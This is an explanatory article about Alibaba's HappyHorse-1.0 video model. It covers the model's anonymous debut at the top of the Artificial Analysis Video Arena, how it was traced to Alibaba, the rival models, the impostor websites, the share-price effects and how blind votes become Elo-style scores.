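# Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and its first place in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena

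## AI video models and their makers in April 2026

HappyHorse-1.0 is an AI model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that generates short video clips. It appeared anonymously on 7 April 2026 in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, a ranking in which people watch two unlabelled clips and vote for the one they prefer. It took first place for silent clips, whether generated from text or from an image. Alibaba confirmed on 10 April that the model was its own, TechNode reported. Developers could pay to use it from 27 April, according to *HappyHorse-1.0 The Top Ranked AI Video Model* (2026), a product page from fal, which sells access to other companies' AI models.

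### What a video model does

Users tell a video model what to make with a written prompt. It can be as short as "a guy does a backflip", an example in OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), or as long as a page of notes on lenses, lighting and camera movement. Text-to-video and image-to-video require slightly different skills. In text-to-video, the model has only the prompt and must create the whole scene from it. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, which becomes the first frame of the clip, and the prompt usually describes what happens next. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, a good image-to-video model has to keep the people, objects and setting of the picture consistent while adding motion.

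Most current video models start from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and remove a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step, until a clip is left. Engineers train them to do this by adding noise to real videos and having the models predict what to remove. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt normally produces a different clip each time.

Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 took first place in the Artificial Analysis Video Arena, which ranks clips with sound and clips without it on separate boards. Video models used to produce silent clips, but by April 2026 the leading ones could generate speech, music and sound effects along with the picture. The separate boards make comparisons fairer, because a viewer may prefer a clip for its soundtrack.

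A business that wants thousands of clips, or wants to build video generation into its own product, uses an API, the interface through which its software sends requests to the model and the business pays for them. The sample request that fal published for HappyHorse is for a five-second widescreen video of a woman in a red coat on a wet city street at night, at a resolution of 1080p, meaning 1,080 rows of pixels. The software sends the request and receives the video's address when the video is finished.

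An API also lets a company sell the use of a model without handing the model over. A model's weights are its internal parameters, a very large set of values fixed by training. If the maker publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. If the maker keeps them private, the weights are closed, and customers depend on the maker's prices and its willingness to keep the service running. HappyHorse is closed, according to fal. Most of its strongest competitors were also closed, and customers of one of them were about to experience the effects of that dependence.

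### The competition

HappyHorse had four prominent rivals, none much more than six months old. OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with a social app for sharing clips. Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) describes the model as having better sound and following prompts more closely. Google offered it to developers through an API and to everyone else through the Gemini app and Flow, its filmmaking tool.

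The two Chinese rivals were newer. Kuaishou, which runs one of China's big short-video platforms, announced Kling 3.0 on 6 February 2026. It could make clips of up to 15 seconds, with speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). Kuaishou also claimed that Kling had gained more than 60 million users since its first version in June 2024, so Kling was an established business.

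TikTok's owner, ByteDance, published *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) six days later. Seedance 2.0 was the model that competitors were trying to beat that spring. Besides a prompt, users could give it up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and use a face from one, a camera movement from another and a rhythm from a third. It made clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, but only at 480p or 720p, which is less sharp than HappyHorse's 1080p.

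ByteDance supported its claims for the model with its own test, described in the technical paper *Seedance 2.0* (2026). On a scale from 1 to 5, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.75 for motion quality in text-to-video, against 3.10 for Kling 3.0, 2.73 for Veo 3.1 and 2.69 for Sora 2 Pro, the higher-quality version of Sora 2. It also came first in the other five categories. Outside experts from the media industry helped design the test, but a company that builds a benchmark and enters its own model will tend to do well, so the result alone is of little use to a buyer.

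The better evidence in the same paper came from outside the company, from Arena.AI, a public site where visitors choose between two anonymous clips. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 ranked first there for both text-to-video and image-to-video. Versions of Google's Veo 3.1 ranked second and third in text-to-video, and Sora 2 Pro ranked fourth. The site listed all of these models as proprietary, so outsiders could compare their clips but could not download the models to check how they worked.

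A different company, Artificial Analysis, runs the Video Arena on the same idea. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded the San Francisco company to compare AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips they run on. It calls itself independent and doesn't sell a video model. Its investors include Nat Friedman, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo, who are prominent in the AI industry. A high rank on its leaderboards is useful to a model's maker because other people cast the votes.

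### OpenAI leaves the market

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, two weeks before HappyHorse appeared, that it would close Sora. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had dropped 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora also used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI wanted its chips and money for products it could sell to businesses. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, cites reports that daily users fell from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or roughly two dollars per daily user.

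Users made Sora clips of Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. doing outlandish things, and OpenAI cracked down only after protests from family estates and an actors' union, as AP (2026) recounted. Disney had nonetheless agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Sora's closure ended that deal before any money changed hands.

Alibaba's HappyHorse went on sale to developers on 27 April, the day after OpenAI shut down the Sora app and website. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the Sora API.

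Sora's closure does not explain the rise of Chinese models in the rankings very well, though Lv and Chen (2026) put the two events side by side in *Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Viral AI Video Model HappyHorse*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. Sora 2 Pro was still on the Arena.AI board on 8 April, with more than 27,000 votes behind its score, and voters ranked the newer Seedance 2.0 above it. The closure mattered more for business, since developers who had built on Sora's API had five months to find another supplier. Lv and Chen describe sellers already adjusting, with ByteDance's video platform Dreamina seeking more power over prices while Google and Kuaishou were cutting theirs.

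### Hollywood against Seedance 2.0

Soon after ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, an AI-generated fight scene between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread online. On 12 February the head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, called on ByteDance to "immediately cease its infringing activity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news on 13 February that Disney had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that usually comes before any lawsuit. According to The Decoder, Disney accused ByteDance in the letter of keeping a pirated library of characters from Marvel, Star Wars and other franchises. The Decoder also reported a similar letter from the studio Paramount Skydance and an investigation in Japan over anime characters.

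The association then sent its own letter on 20 February, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". This was its first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

The studios objected on copyright grounds to the use of their films and characters. TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and likenesses without their consent. A company could settle the copyright complaint by paying the studios and still have to address the union's.

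ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but it did not say how, as the European Commission IP Helpdesk (2026) noted in March. Later, when ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, its video-editing app with a reported 736 million monthly mobile users, it blocked uploaded pictures that show real faces or copyrighted characters. A picture filter is less effective for text-to-video than for image-to-video, because a text-to-video user can just type a character's name. It was unclear whether the safeguards covered clips made through other companies' APIs. The dispute was still unresolved when *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* appeared that spring.

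ByteDance still led the rankings, and the business reasons for its lead looked sound. Xie Siyuan, an investment manager whom Lv and Chen interviewed, said that the best video generators were becoming alike in their core abilities, so competition now depended on computing power, data and the means to keep improving. He thought platforms that already hold huge stores of video had the advantage, and he named ByteDance and Kuaishou but not Alibaba.

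### Alibaba's Wan models and the Token Hub

Alibaba is best known for its shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and for its cloud computing business. Its earlier work on video generation centred on Wan, a family of models from Tongyi Lab, the company's main AI research group. In February 2025 Alibaba released the weights of Wan2.1 for anyone to download. Wan2.7 came out in April 2026, the same month as HappyHorse-1.0.

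Between those releases Alibaba had rearranged its AI business. On 16 March 2026 it created Alibaba Token Hub, or ATH, a business group under the direct control of its chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). Tokens are the small units of data that AI models take in and put out, and companies commonly charge for AI by the token. Wu described the group's mission to staff as "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". It joined five units, whose work PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* lists from the company's announcement:

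- Tongyi Laboratory, which builds the large general-purpose models;
- the MaaS (model as a service) business line, which builds the technical infrastructure for AI;
- the Qwen unit, which makes an AI assistant for individuals;
- the Wukong unit, which was new and makes an AI work platform for companies;
- the AI Innovation unit, which explores new applications.

Wu reorganised Alibaba's AI leadership again on 8 April, the day after HappyHorse appeared in the Video Arena. He turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit under Zhou Jingren and set up a technology committee, which he leads, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reported. He had recently told investors that he expected cloud and AI revenue to pass $100 billion a year within five years, mainly through selling models as a service. Charging customers by the second to use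 a video model through an API suits that plan better than letting them download it for free.

Alibaba credited HappyHorse to ATH's innovation unit. DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* names a team called Future Life Lab and places it inside the Taobao and Tmall shopping group until a later merger with the Tongyi unit. The lab may have moved, or answered to both groups for a time, but Alibaba's statement doesn't make this clear. Either way, HappyHorse came from outside the team that built Wan.

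## How an anonymous model was traced to Alibaba

Artificial Analysis put HappyHorse-1.0 on its Video Arena leaderboards without naming its maker. English-language accounts mostly date this to Tuesday 7 April, while Wallstreetcn's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* (2026) reports that the model took first place in the early hours of 8 April. The two dates are compatible because Beijing is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco in April, so the early hours of 8 April in Beijing are still 7 April in San Francisco.

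People online immediately began debating whether the model came from Alibaba, its rival Tencent or an independent developer, according to Invezz's *What is the HappyHorse AI model everyone is talking about?* The name didn't help much, since Alibaba and Tencent each have a founder surnamed Ma, which is also the Chinese word for horse. Many people in China's AI and investment circles settled on Alibaba, Ding reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba claims viral Happy Horse AI model in latest breakthrough*.

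The first real evidence came from The Information, a technology news site, before Alibaba had said anything in public. Two sources with knowledge of Alibaba's involvement told the site that the company had released the model anonymously. One added that Alibaba's cloud computing unit was preparing to offer it to business customers, according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Anonymously Launches New AI Video Model*, a short summary of the report.

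On Friday 10 April, a newly created account on X posted that HappyHorse-1.0 belonged to the AI Innovation Unit of Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) and was still under development. The new account was weak evidence, particularly since strangers were already running websites in the model's name. Alibaba settled the question by confirming to the American broadcaster CNBC that the post was authentic, according to both Invezz and Keegan (*Creator of popular, mysterious “HappyHorse” text-to-video model is Alibaba*).

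Alibaba told Bloomberg, Yicai and Wallstreetcn much the same thing that day, and by late evening Beijing time Caixin had reported the story in *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). The company said the model was in closed testing and an API would follow soon. Machine Heart's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Generation Leaderboard* gave a target of around 30 April for the API, which opened three days earlier.

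fal dates Alibaba's disclosure to 9 April, and the time difference probably explains this too. Until three in the afternoon of 10 April in Beijing, it was still 9 April in California. Either way, the model went without a public owner for less than three days.

### What the pseudonym hid, and from whom

HappyHorse's maker submitted it under a pseudonym that didn't reveal who had made it. The pseudonym didn't make the vote any more blind, because no clip in the Video Arena carries its maker's name. Someone comparing HappyHorse with Seedance couldn't see ByteDance's name either. Wallstreetcn still praised the launch for relying on the product and not on a "brand halo".

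Artificial Analysis probably also knew at least something about who made the model. It needs access to a model to generate clips, so it must have dealt with somebody, though Alibaba has not said what it told the firm. The journalists, investors, possible customers and rival companies reading the leaderboard did not know who had made the model.

Anonymity was useful to Alibaba mainly because it limited the harm a poor result could do. According to Ding, the company's highest-ranked Wan model was about 20 places below HappyHorse. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen language models, had also announced on 4 March that he was stepping down, and several other core members of the team resigned or changed jobs. Wallstreetcn recalled people saying at the time that Qwen was "losing its soul". If Alibaba had announced a new video model with fanfare and voters had ranked it fifteenth,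 the result would have reinforced that view. Because the model was anonymous, Alibaba could have quietly withdrawn it after such a result.

Because the model did well, releasing it anonymously did not reduce Alibaba's publicity and may have increased it. There was no advance campaign, so the first news story was the ranking itself, the second was the question of who had made the model, and the third was that Alibaba had.

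HappyHorse reached first place on 8 April, the day of Eddie Wu's second reorganisation. Wallstreetcn also thought the timing was hard to call a coincidence, but it could easily have been one, since Alibaba could choose when to submit the model but the public's votes determined its rank.

Because the model was anonymous, nobody had to answer for it. A company that launches a video model under its own name usually publishes at least a description, a price and some rules about what users may make. After Hollywood's complaints about Seedance 2.0, two obvious questions about any new leader in AI video were what its maker had trained it on and whether it would block requests for famous faces, but for those first days there was nobody to ask. Many people were making claims about the model, and there was no official description to check them against.

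Anonymous launches were already common in the industry. heise's *Happy Horse* compares this one with Hunter Alpha, a "mystery model" that had caused a stir shortly before and turned out to be MiMo-V2 from Xiaomi, a company best known for its phones. Both models came from large Chinese companies that few people would have named as the leader in the relevant field, and both companies came forward after their model had impressed people. heise suggests that Chinese developers in particular expect an anonymous launch to attract more attention than an ordinary one.

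Such precedents can make anonymous models look stronger as a group than they are, because makers have every reason to claim the successes and no reason to claim the rest. A maker can also test several versions in private and reveal only the best, which is a problem for vote-based rankings whether or not the final entry carries a name.

### Zheng Bo and Zhang Di

Accounts of HappyHorse name two different people as its leader. The evidence for Zheng Bo is better because Alibaba's ATH confirmed that his team developed the model, according to Machine Heart. Informed sources also named him to Wallstreetcn.

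Zheng is an Alibaba vice-president with a doctorate from Tsinghua University. He worked at Google from 2006 to 2017, where he led teams for display advertising and maps. At Alibaba he ran the search and recommendation algorithms that decide which products Taobao shoppers see. He then became chief technology officer of Alimama, the group's advertising business, and later headed algorithm technology for the whole Taobao and Tmall group. Wallstreetcn wrote that before HappyHorse nobody associated him with training models.

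Zhang Di was a director at Alibaba from 2010 to 2022, then moved to Kuaishou as a vice-president and became the technical architect of Kling, one of the models that HappyHorse overtook. He returned to Alibaba in late 2025 to lead the Future Life Lab, and HappyHorse appeared within months. This account comes from fal, an official seller of the model, but the same web page attributes the claim about Zhang to the team's marketing materials and says nobody has independently verified it. Chinese technology media were circulating his name before Alibaba said anything.

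Both accounts could be true if Zheng is the executive in charge of the team and Zhang heads the lab that did the technical work. That division would fit both careers and explain why Alibaba named the senior executive while the rumours named the engineer, but it is an inference. Alibaba has confirmed that Zheng leads the team, while Zhang's role is likely but unconfirmed.

Some accounts call the HappyHorse team the Taotian Future Life Lab (others translate it as Future Living Lab). Taotian is the Chinese short name for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall shopping group. Wallstreetcn reported that Alibaba moved the team from that group into ATH's AI innovation unit during its latest restructuring. People who first credited HappyHorse to Taobao and Tmall were therefore naming the team's former group.

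After the move, ATH contained both Zheng's team and the Wan team in Tongyi Lab. Wallstreetcn argued that the two would divide the work, with Tongyi doing fundamental research and Zheng's team working from users' needs, and would share computing power and data. It distinguished this from horse racing, the common practice at Chinese companies of letting internal teams compete on the same product. Ding noted that Alibaba had not previously spoken in public about supporting parallel teams. The division of labour may be real, but it was less clear in practice in April, when both teams had a new general-purpose video generator and one team's model ranked far above the other's previous best.

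Alibaba presented HappyHorse as part of a wider programme to explore new ways for people to interact with AI. Wallstreetcn reported that Zheng's team was developing another model, which would be multimodal, able to handle more than one kind of material, such as text, pictures and sound.

### How much the news moved Alibaba's shares

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 8% on Wednesday 8 April and closed 6.75% higher. Ding linked the rise to investors who had guessed that HappyHorse was Alibaba's. The shares gained another 2.12% on Friday, when the company confirmed it. These gains don't establish that the video model made Alibaba almost 9% more valuable in three days.

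Most of Wednesday's rise had another cause. The United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil, after more than a month of war. Share prices jumped across Asia and Europe, as RTHK's *HK stocks close more than 3pc higher after Iran deal* (2026) reported. Hong Kong's exchange had also been closed for a five-day holiday break, according to Gaby Lin (2026), in *Hong Kong stocks surge following news of Middle East ceasefire agreement*, so investors there were reacting to several days' news at once. The closing figures in LB Select's *Hong Kong Stocks Close* (2026) show how widely the gains spread:

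| Company or index | Change on 8 April |
|---|---|
| Meituan (food delivery) | +10.28% |
| SMIC (computer chips) | +10.10% |
| Alibaba | +6.75% |
| Xiaomi (phones and cars) | +6.09% |
| Hang Seng Tech Index (30 large technology companies) | +5.22% |
| Kuaishou (maker of Kling) | +4.01% |
| Tencent | +3.84% |
| Hang Seng Index (Hong Kong's main index) | +3.09% |

The fairest comparison for Alibaba's shares is the technology index, which they beat by about 1.5 percentage points. HappyHorse could explain roughly that much at most, unless Alibaba would otherwise have lagged behind its peers. The true figure may well be lower, because there was other news about the company. Benzinga's *Alibaba Stock Jumps As Trump's Iran Ceasefire Triggers Massive Tech Rally* (2026) credited the rise in its New York shares to the ceasefire and a new computing cluster with 10,000 AI chips. Zhang Shidong, in *Stocks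 rise and oil slumps on US-Iran truce*, linked the jump in Alibaba and other AI stocks to China's construction of large data centres. Wu's reorganisation also came on the same day.

Kuaishou's share price is another rough check on how investors saw HappyHorse. If they had seen it as a serious threat to existing video models, they should have marked down Kuaishou, which makes Kling. Its shares trailed the technology index by a little over a point but still did better than those of Tencent, which had less to lose.

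Friday is a cleaner test, since the news was specific to Alibaba and the market was calmer. The Hang Seng Index rose 0.55%, according to RTHK's *HK stocks rise as Shanghai snaps weekly losing streak* (2026), so Alibaba's shares beat it by about 1.6 percentage points. But by then many investors had guessed that the model was Alibaba's, and The Information had published its report, so part of the effect may have come earlier. A gap of that size is also not unusual for a big technology company on a day without news.

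The share price movements over the two days are consistent with a small boost from HappyHorse but don't prove one. Thomas Chong, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients that week that the model "is a success" for Alibaba. He may have been right, but the ceasefire had a much larger effect on the share price.

### The impostor sites

While Alibaba kept quiet, other people put up several unofficial websites for its model, some of which went well beyond fan pages. TechNode reported that the company said on 10 April that HappyHorse had no official website.

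One of them, happy-horse.art, promoted itself through a press release dated 8 April. The release described its publisher, "HappyHorse AI", as an independent research collective and HappyHorse-1.0 as completely open source. It promised the model's full weights and code on GitHub, with a licence for commercial use and a one-click installation. It also quoted the "development team" as saying that innovation no longer needed "closed-source walls", and gave a contact address in Alabama. In fact, the developers worked for Alibaba and the model is closed.

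The release was more convincing than it should have been because parts of it were right. It named the Future Life Lab and ATH's innovation division two days before Alibaba did, probably by copying Chinese reports, but it said the team had left to become independent. It also appeared on ordinary news sites, including Tullahoma News, as *HappyHorse-1.0 Crowned #1 Open-Source AI Video Generator* (2026). A paid distribution service placed it there, so it could have appeared without a reporter checking it.

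The same service distributed a release for another site, happyhorses.io, and the financial site Barchart (2026) carried it. This release was careful about the model's origins, mentioning the theory about Zhang Di and saying that no organisation had claimed HappyHorse, although it was dated 10 April, the day Alibaba claimed it. But the site was deceptively advertised as an "early-access portal" where anyone could try the model in a browser without registering, while the release noted that Artificial Analysis listed the API as "Coming soon". Alibaba was still testing the model internally, so a public website with no connection to the company could hardly have been running it. Visitors who got a video probably got one from some other model.

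Alibaba's statement didn't stop this. On 16 April, ACCESS Newswire (2026) distributed a press release from Montgomery, Alabama, that still advertised happy-horse.art and cited tests on the site's generator as evidence of the model's quality.

The sites misled careful readers too. heise, a respected German technology publisher, called the model open source and referred to "the Happy Horse website" as a place to try it, in the same article that relayed The Information's report about Alibaba. fal's product page attributes several technical details to "the team's own sites", including a size of 15 billion parameters, which the happy-horse.art release also gives. If Alibaba had no official site, it is unclear whose sites those were. The number could still be correct, but its appearance on dozens of pages is weak evidence for it, since the pages may have copied it from one another.

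The model eventually got an official website, happyhorse.cn, according to Caijing's *HappyHorse 1.1上线，阿里携百万商单同步启动“HorsePower · AI影像大赛”* (2026). When Alibaba launched HappyHorse 1.1 on 22 June, it also opened a video competition and told entrants to submit their work there.

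## How blind votes put HappyHorse-1.0 first

Artificial Analysis used thousands of blind votes to score each video model, then ranked the models by score. HappyHorse has a clear lead over ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 for silent clips but no dependable lead for clips with sound.

### One vote

In April, Artificial Analysis published clips that HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 had made from the same prompt, about a timid traffic cone that dreams of marking the finish line of a big race. A construction worker accidentally sets it up at the end of a marathon, and the other cones watch on television. The prompt specifies the look of a Pixar cartoon and the sound of traffic, then a cheering crowd, then uplifting music. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, reproduces the full prompt in its blog post *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon*.

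Before a vote, Artificial Analysis sends the same text prompt to each model, using the same settings as far as the models allow. By December 2026 it was requesting ten seconds of widescreen video at 1080p, or the closest setting a model supported. The voter sees two of the finished clips in random left-right order, without the models' names.

The voter then picks one of the two clips. In January 2026 the Artificial Analysis voting page had keyboard shortcuts for choosing the left or right clip, pausing and restarting. It had no shortcut for a tie, so someone who liked both clips equally apparently had to choose one anyway.

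Each vote records only a result, such as "HappyHorse beat Seedance 2.0 on this prompt". A strong preference counts the same as a slight one, and voters don't have to give a reason. Artificial Analysis then recalculates every model's score, and by December it was doing so hourly. A single vote has little effect. On 8 April, when HappyHorse had about 5,000 votes for silent text-to-video, one more win would have raised its score by less than a tenth of a point.

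Artificial Analysis says it draws the Video Arena's prompts from a set it put together itself. Dora (2026) wrote in *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* that users submit their own prompts or pictures and the system then generates two clips, which is how the rival site Arena works. A fixed set makes the contest fairer because every model gets the same kinds of task, but the results also depend on which prompts Artificial Analysis chose.

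### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would win more often than one that mostly met strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

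P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 2, A should win three votes in five, or 60%.

A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. It raises a model's strength if the model has won more often than that strength predicts, given the opponents it met, and lowers it if the model has won less often. The search ends when each model's predicted number of wins matches its real number.

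Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 votes out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 100. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. A should therefore win about 69% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. This is how Artificial Analysis can rank dozens of models that have seldom been compared directly. The method assumes that each model has one strength that holds against every opponent, which can be wrong. If people compared A with C and split evenly, no three strengths would fit all the results, and the calculated strengths would be a compromise.

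Strengths are awkward to read, so Artificial Analysis converts them to the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. On that scale a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points higher. If d is A's score minus B's, then s_B / s_A equals 10^(−d/400), and the first formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models have equal scores, each should win 50% of the votes between them. A model 100 points ahead should win 64%, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%.

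The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score means nothing on its own. Adding 500 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by choosing a reference model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Seedance 1.5 pro, an older ByteDance model, at exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, which shows that it was the reference. HappyHorse's 1,211 on that board meant that it should beat Seedance 1.5 pro in about 77% of votes. By December the reference for text-to-video was Kling 3.0, so a change in HappyHorse's score between spring and winter doesn't by itself show that viewers changed their minds.

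Scores from different boards aren't comparable, because each board has its own votes. In early April, HappyHorse scored 1392 for silent image-to-video and 1333 for silent text-to-video, but its lead over Seedance 2.0 was smaller in image-to-video, at 37 points compared with 60. Atlas Cloud correctly pointed out that HappyHorse's silent image-to-video score on 13 April was the highest recorded on the platform, but that record is weak evidence of the model's quality.

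Many explanations of HappyHorse's rank describe Elo's original chess procedure instead. In that version the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. fal explains the ranking this way, and so does Cutout.Pro's *Why HappyHorse-1.0 Hit #1 on the AI Video Leaderboard*. The rule is:

new score = old score + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the organiser picks K. With K at 32, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. A large K lets a few recent votes swing the ranking, while a small K makes a new model climb slowly. The order of the votes also affects the ratings, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a video model that stays the same.

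Rankings made with the step-by-step method depend heavily on such settings, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The Bradley-Terry method has no settings to choose, and the researchers thought it could be the best option when there are many votes and each model has had a similar number of comparisons. Artificial Analysis now fits all its votes at once with Bradley-Terry. In the spring it mentioned only an "Elo rating system", so it is unclear which method it used in April. Both methods use the same formula for P, so a given gap in scores means the same win rate in either.

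### Whose votes counted

The press assumed the voters were members of the public. Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind* described them as ordinary users from around the world. Artificial Analysis gave the same impression in June, when it still credited the ranking on its leaderboard to "blind user votes".

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the image-to-video leaderboard as it stood in October, scores for clips with sound came only from "validated private evaluators", whom the firm had screened. Scores for silent clips also included public votes, but only those cast before 1 January 2026. HappyHorse entered in April, so under the October rule no public vote could have counted for or against it on either image-to-video board. Older public votes could have affected its score for silent clips only indirectly, by helping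 to set the scores of the models it faced.

The October page explains the October scores, but Artificial Analysis may have had a different rule in April. Perhaps it stopped counting public votes at New Year and left the old wording on its website for months. "User" is vague enough to cover a private evaluator. Or perhaps it counted public votes through the spring and later removed them, using 1 January as the cut-off.

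Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed 8,350 votes for HappyHorse-1.0 in August but only 3,501 in October. Artificial Analysis had clearly stopped counting many votes, which fits the idea that it removed public ones after the fact. But the October board also had a new version number, and the firm may have dropped the votes because it had changed the prompts or the clips.

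The votes that counted could have come from the public, screened evaluators or both, so it is uncertain whether the general public chose HappyHorse.

### The scores from April to June

HappyHorse's scores changed almost daily in April, and several writers recorded them. Dora's record is the earliest. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on a website for programmers, is the most useful because it includes margins of error and vote counts for 8 April. WaveSpeed (2026) recorded the scores on the two leaderboards for silent video at about the same time, and Cutout.Pro recorded the scores on all four leaderboards about a week later.

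These sources are imperfect. Some of them sell access to video models, Atlas Cloud wrongly called HappyHorse open source, and the figures for 10 April come from a press release on Barchart for happyhorses.io, one of the impostor sites. The numbers are probably still right, because HappyHorse's scores for silent video rise steadily from one source to the next, while Seedance 2.0's score for silent text-to-video stays at 1273 or 1274.

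The figures in brackets show how far HappyHorse was ahead of or behind Seedance 2.0, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Date in 2026 | Text-to-video, silent | Image-to-video, silent | Text-to-video, audio | Image-to-video, audio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | 1333 (+60) | 1392 (+37) | 1205 (−14) | 1161 (−1) | Dora |
| 7 April | 1347 (+74) | – | – | – | Machine Heart |
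| 8 April | 1355 ±11, 5,062 votes (+82) | – | – | – | *Happy Horse 1.0* |
| About 9 April | 1357 (+84) | 1402 (+47) | – | – | WaveSpeed |
| 10 April | 1374 ±9, 7,932 votes (+101) | – | 1222 (first) | – | Barchart |
| 13 April | 1384 (+111) | 1413 | within 2 points | within 2 points | Atlas Cloud |
| Mid-April | 1387 (+113) | 1415 (+57) | 1236 (+12) | 1163 (−2) | Cutout.Pro |
| About late April | first | first | first | 1168 (−14) | *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* |
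| June | 1357 (+84) | – | 1211 ±10, 6,857 votes (0) | – | Artificial Analysis |

The formula converts these gaps into expected shares of the vote. In the earliest figures, HappyHorse's 60-point lead in silent text-to-video means it should win about 58.5% of votes against Seedance 2.0, and its 37-point lead in silent image-to-video means about 55%. With sound, Seedance 2.0 led by 14 points in text-to-video, or about 52% of votes, and by one point in image-to-video, or practically 50%.

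HappyHorse's biggest recorded lead over Seedance 2.0, 113 points in mid-April, corresponds to an expected win rate of about 66%. At a lead of 111 points, Seedance 2.0 would still win more than one vote in three, although Atlas Cloud wrote that users "overwhelmingly chose" HappyHorse at that gap.

The lead was still large by the standards of this leaderboard. Machine Heart noted that only about 70 points separated second place from nineteenth, so HappyHorse was further ahead of Seedance 2.0 than Seedance 2.0 was ahead of nineteenth place. On 8 April, SkyReels V4, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, was third with 1245 ±9 and Kling 3.0 was fourth with 1242 ±9. The gap between those two was within the margin of error, so their order could easily have been reversed. HappyHorse, at 1355, was too far ahead for errors of that size to change its rank.

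### How sure the silent lead was

The ±11 next to HappyHorse's score on 8 April is a 95% confidence interval, so given the number of votes, the score plausibly lay between 1344 and 1366. Seedance 2.0 had 1273 ±8 from 8,130 votes, a plausible range of 1265 to 1281. *Happy Horse 1.0* pointed out that the two ranges don't overlap and called the separation clean.

That is correct, but the margin of error of the gap itself is more informative. The two errors are unlikely to be at their worst in opposite directions at once, so adding 11 and 8 would exaggerate the doubt. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to square them, add them and take the square root:

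√(11² + 8²) = √185 ≈ 14

HappyHorse led by 82 points, give or take 14. That corresponds to winning about 60% to 63% of votes, with 61.6% as the best estimate. The lead was about six times its margin of error, so luck in the voting can't explain it.

A rough check shows the published margins are about the right size. For 5,062 votes split roughly evenly, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Near an even split, each Elo point changes the win rate by about 0.14 percentage points, so the margin is about 10 Elo points, close to the published 11. The same calculation for Seedance 2.0's 8,130 votes gives just under 8 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, Artificial Analysis would need four times as many votes to halve it.

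The sources give no margins of error from April for silent image-to-video. If they were about ±10 points for each model, which is typical of these boards, the margin of error on the gap would again be about 14 points. The earliest lead, 37 points, was well above that and had grown to 57 by mid-April, so first place for silent clips was firm in both categories.

fal warned that scores based on early vote counts could shift, and HappyHorse's did shift, by more than its margin of error suggested. Between 8 and 10 April it gained about 2,870 votes and 19 points. For the new votes to raise the overall score that much, they must have been equivalent to a score of about 1407 on their own, roughly 50 points better than the earlier votes. The margin of error for that difference is about 17 points, so something other than luck was probably at work. The later votes may have involved different people,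 prompts or opponents. A confidence interval assumes that all such conditions stay the same.

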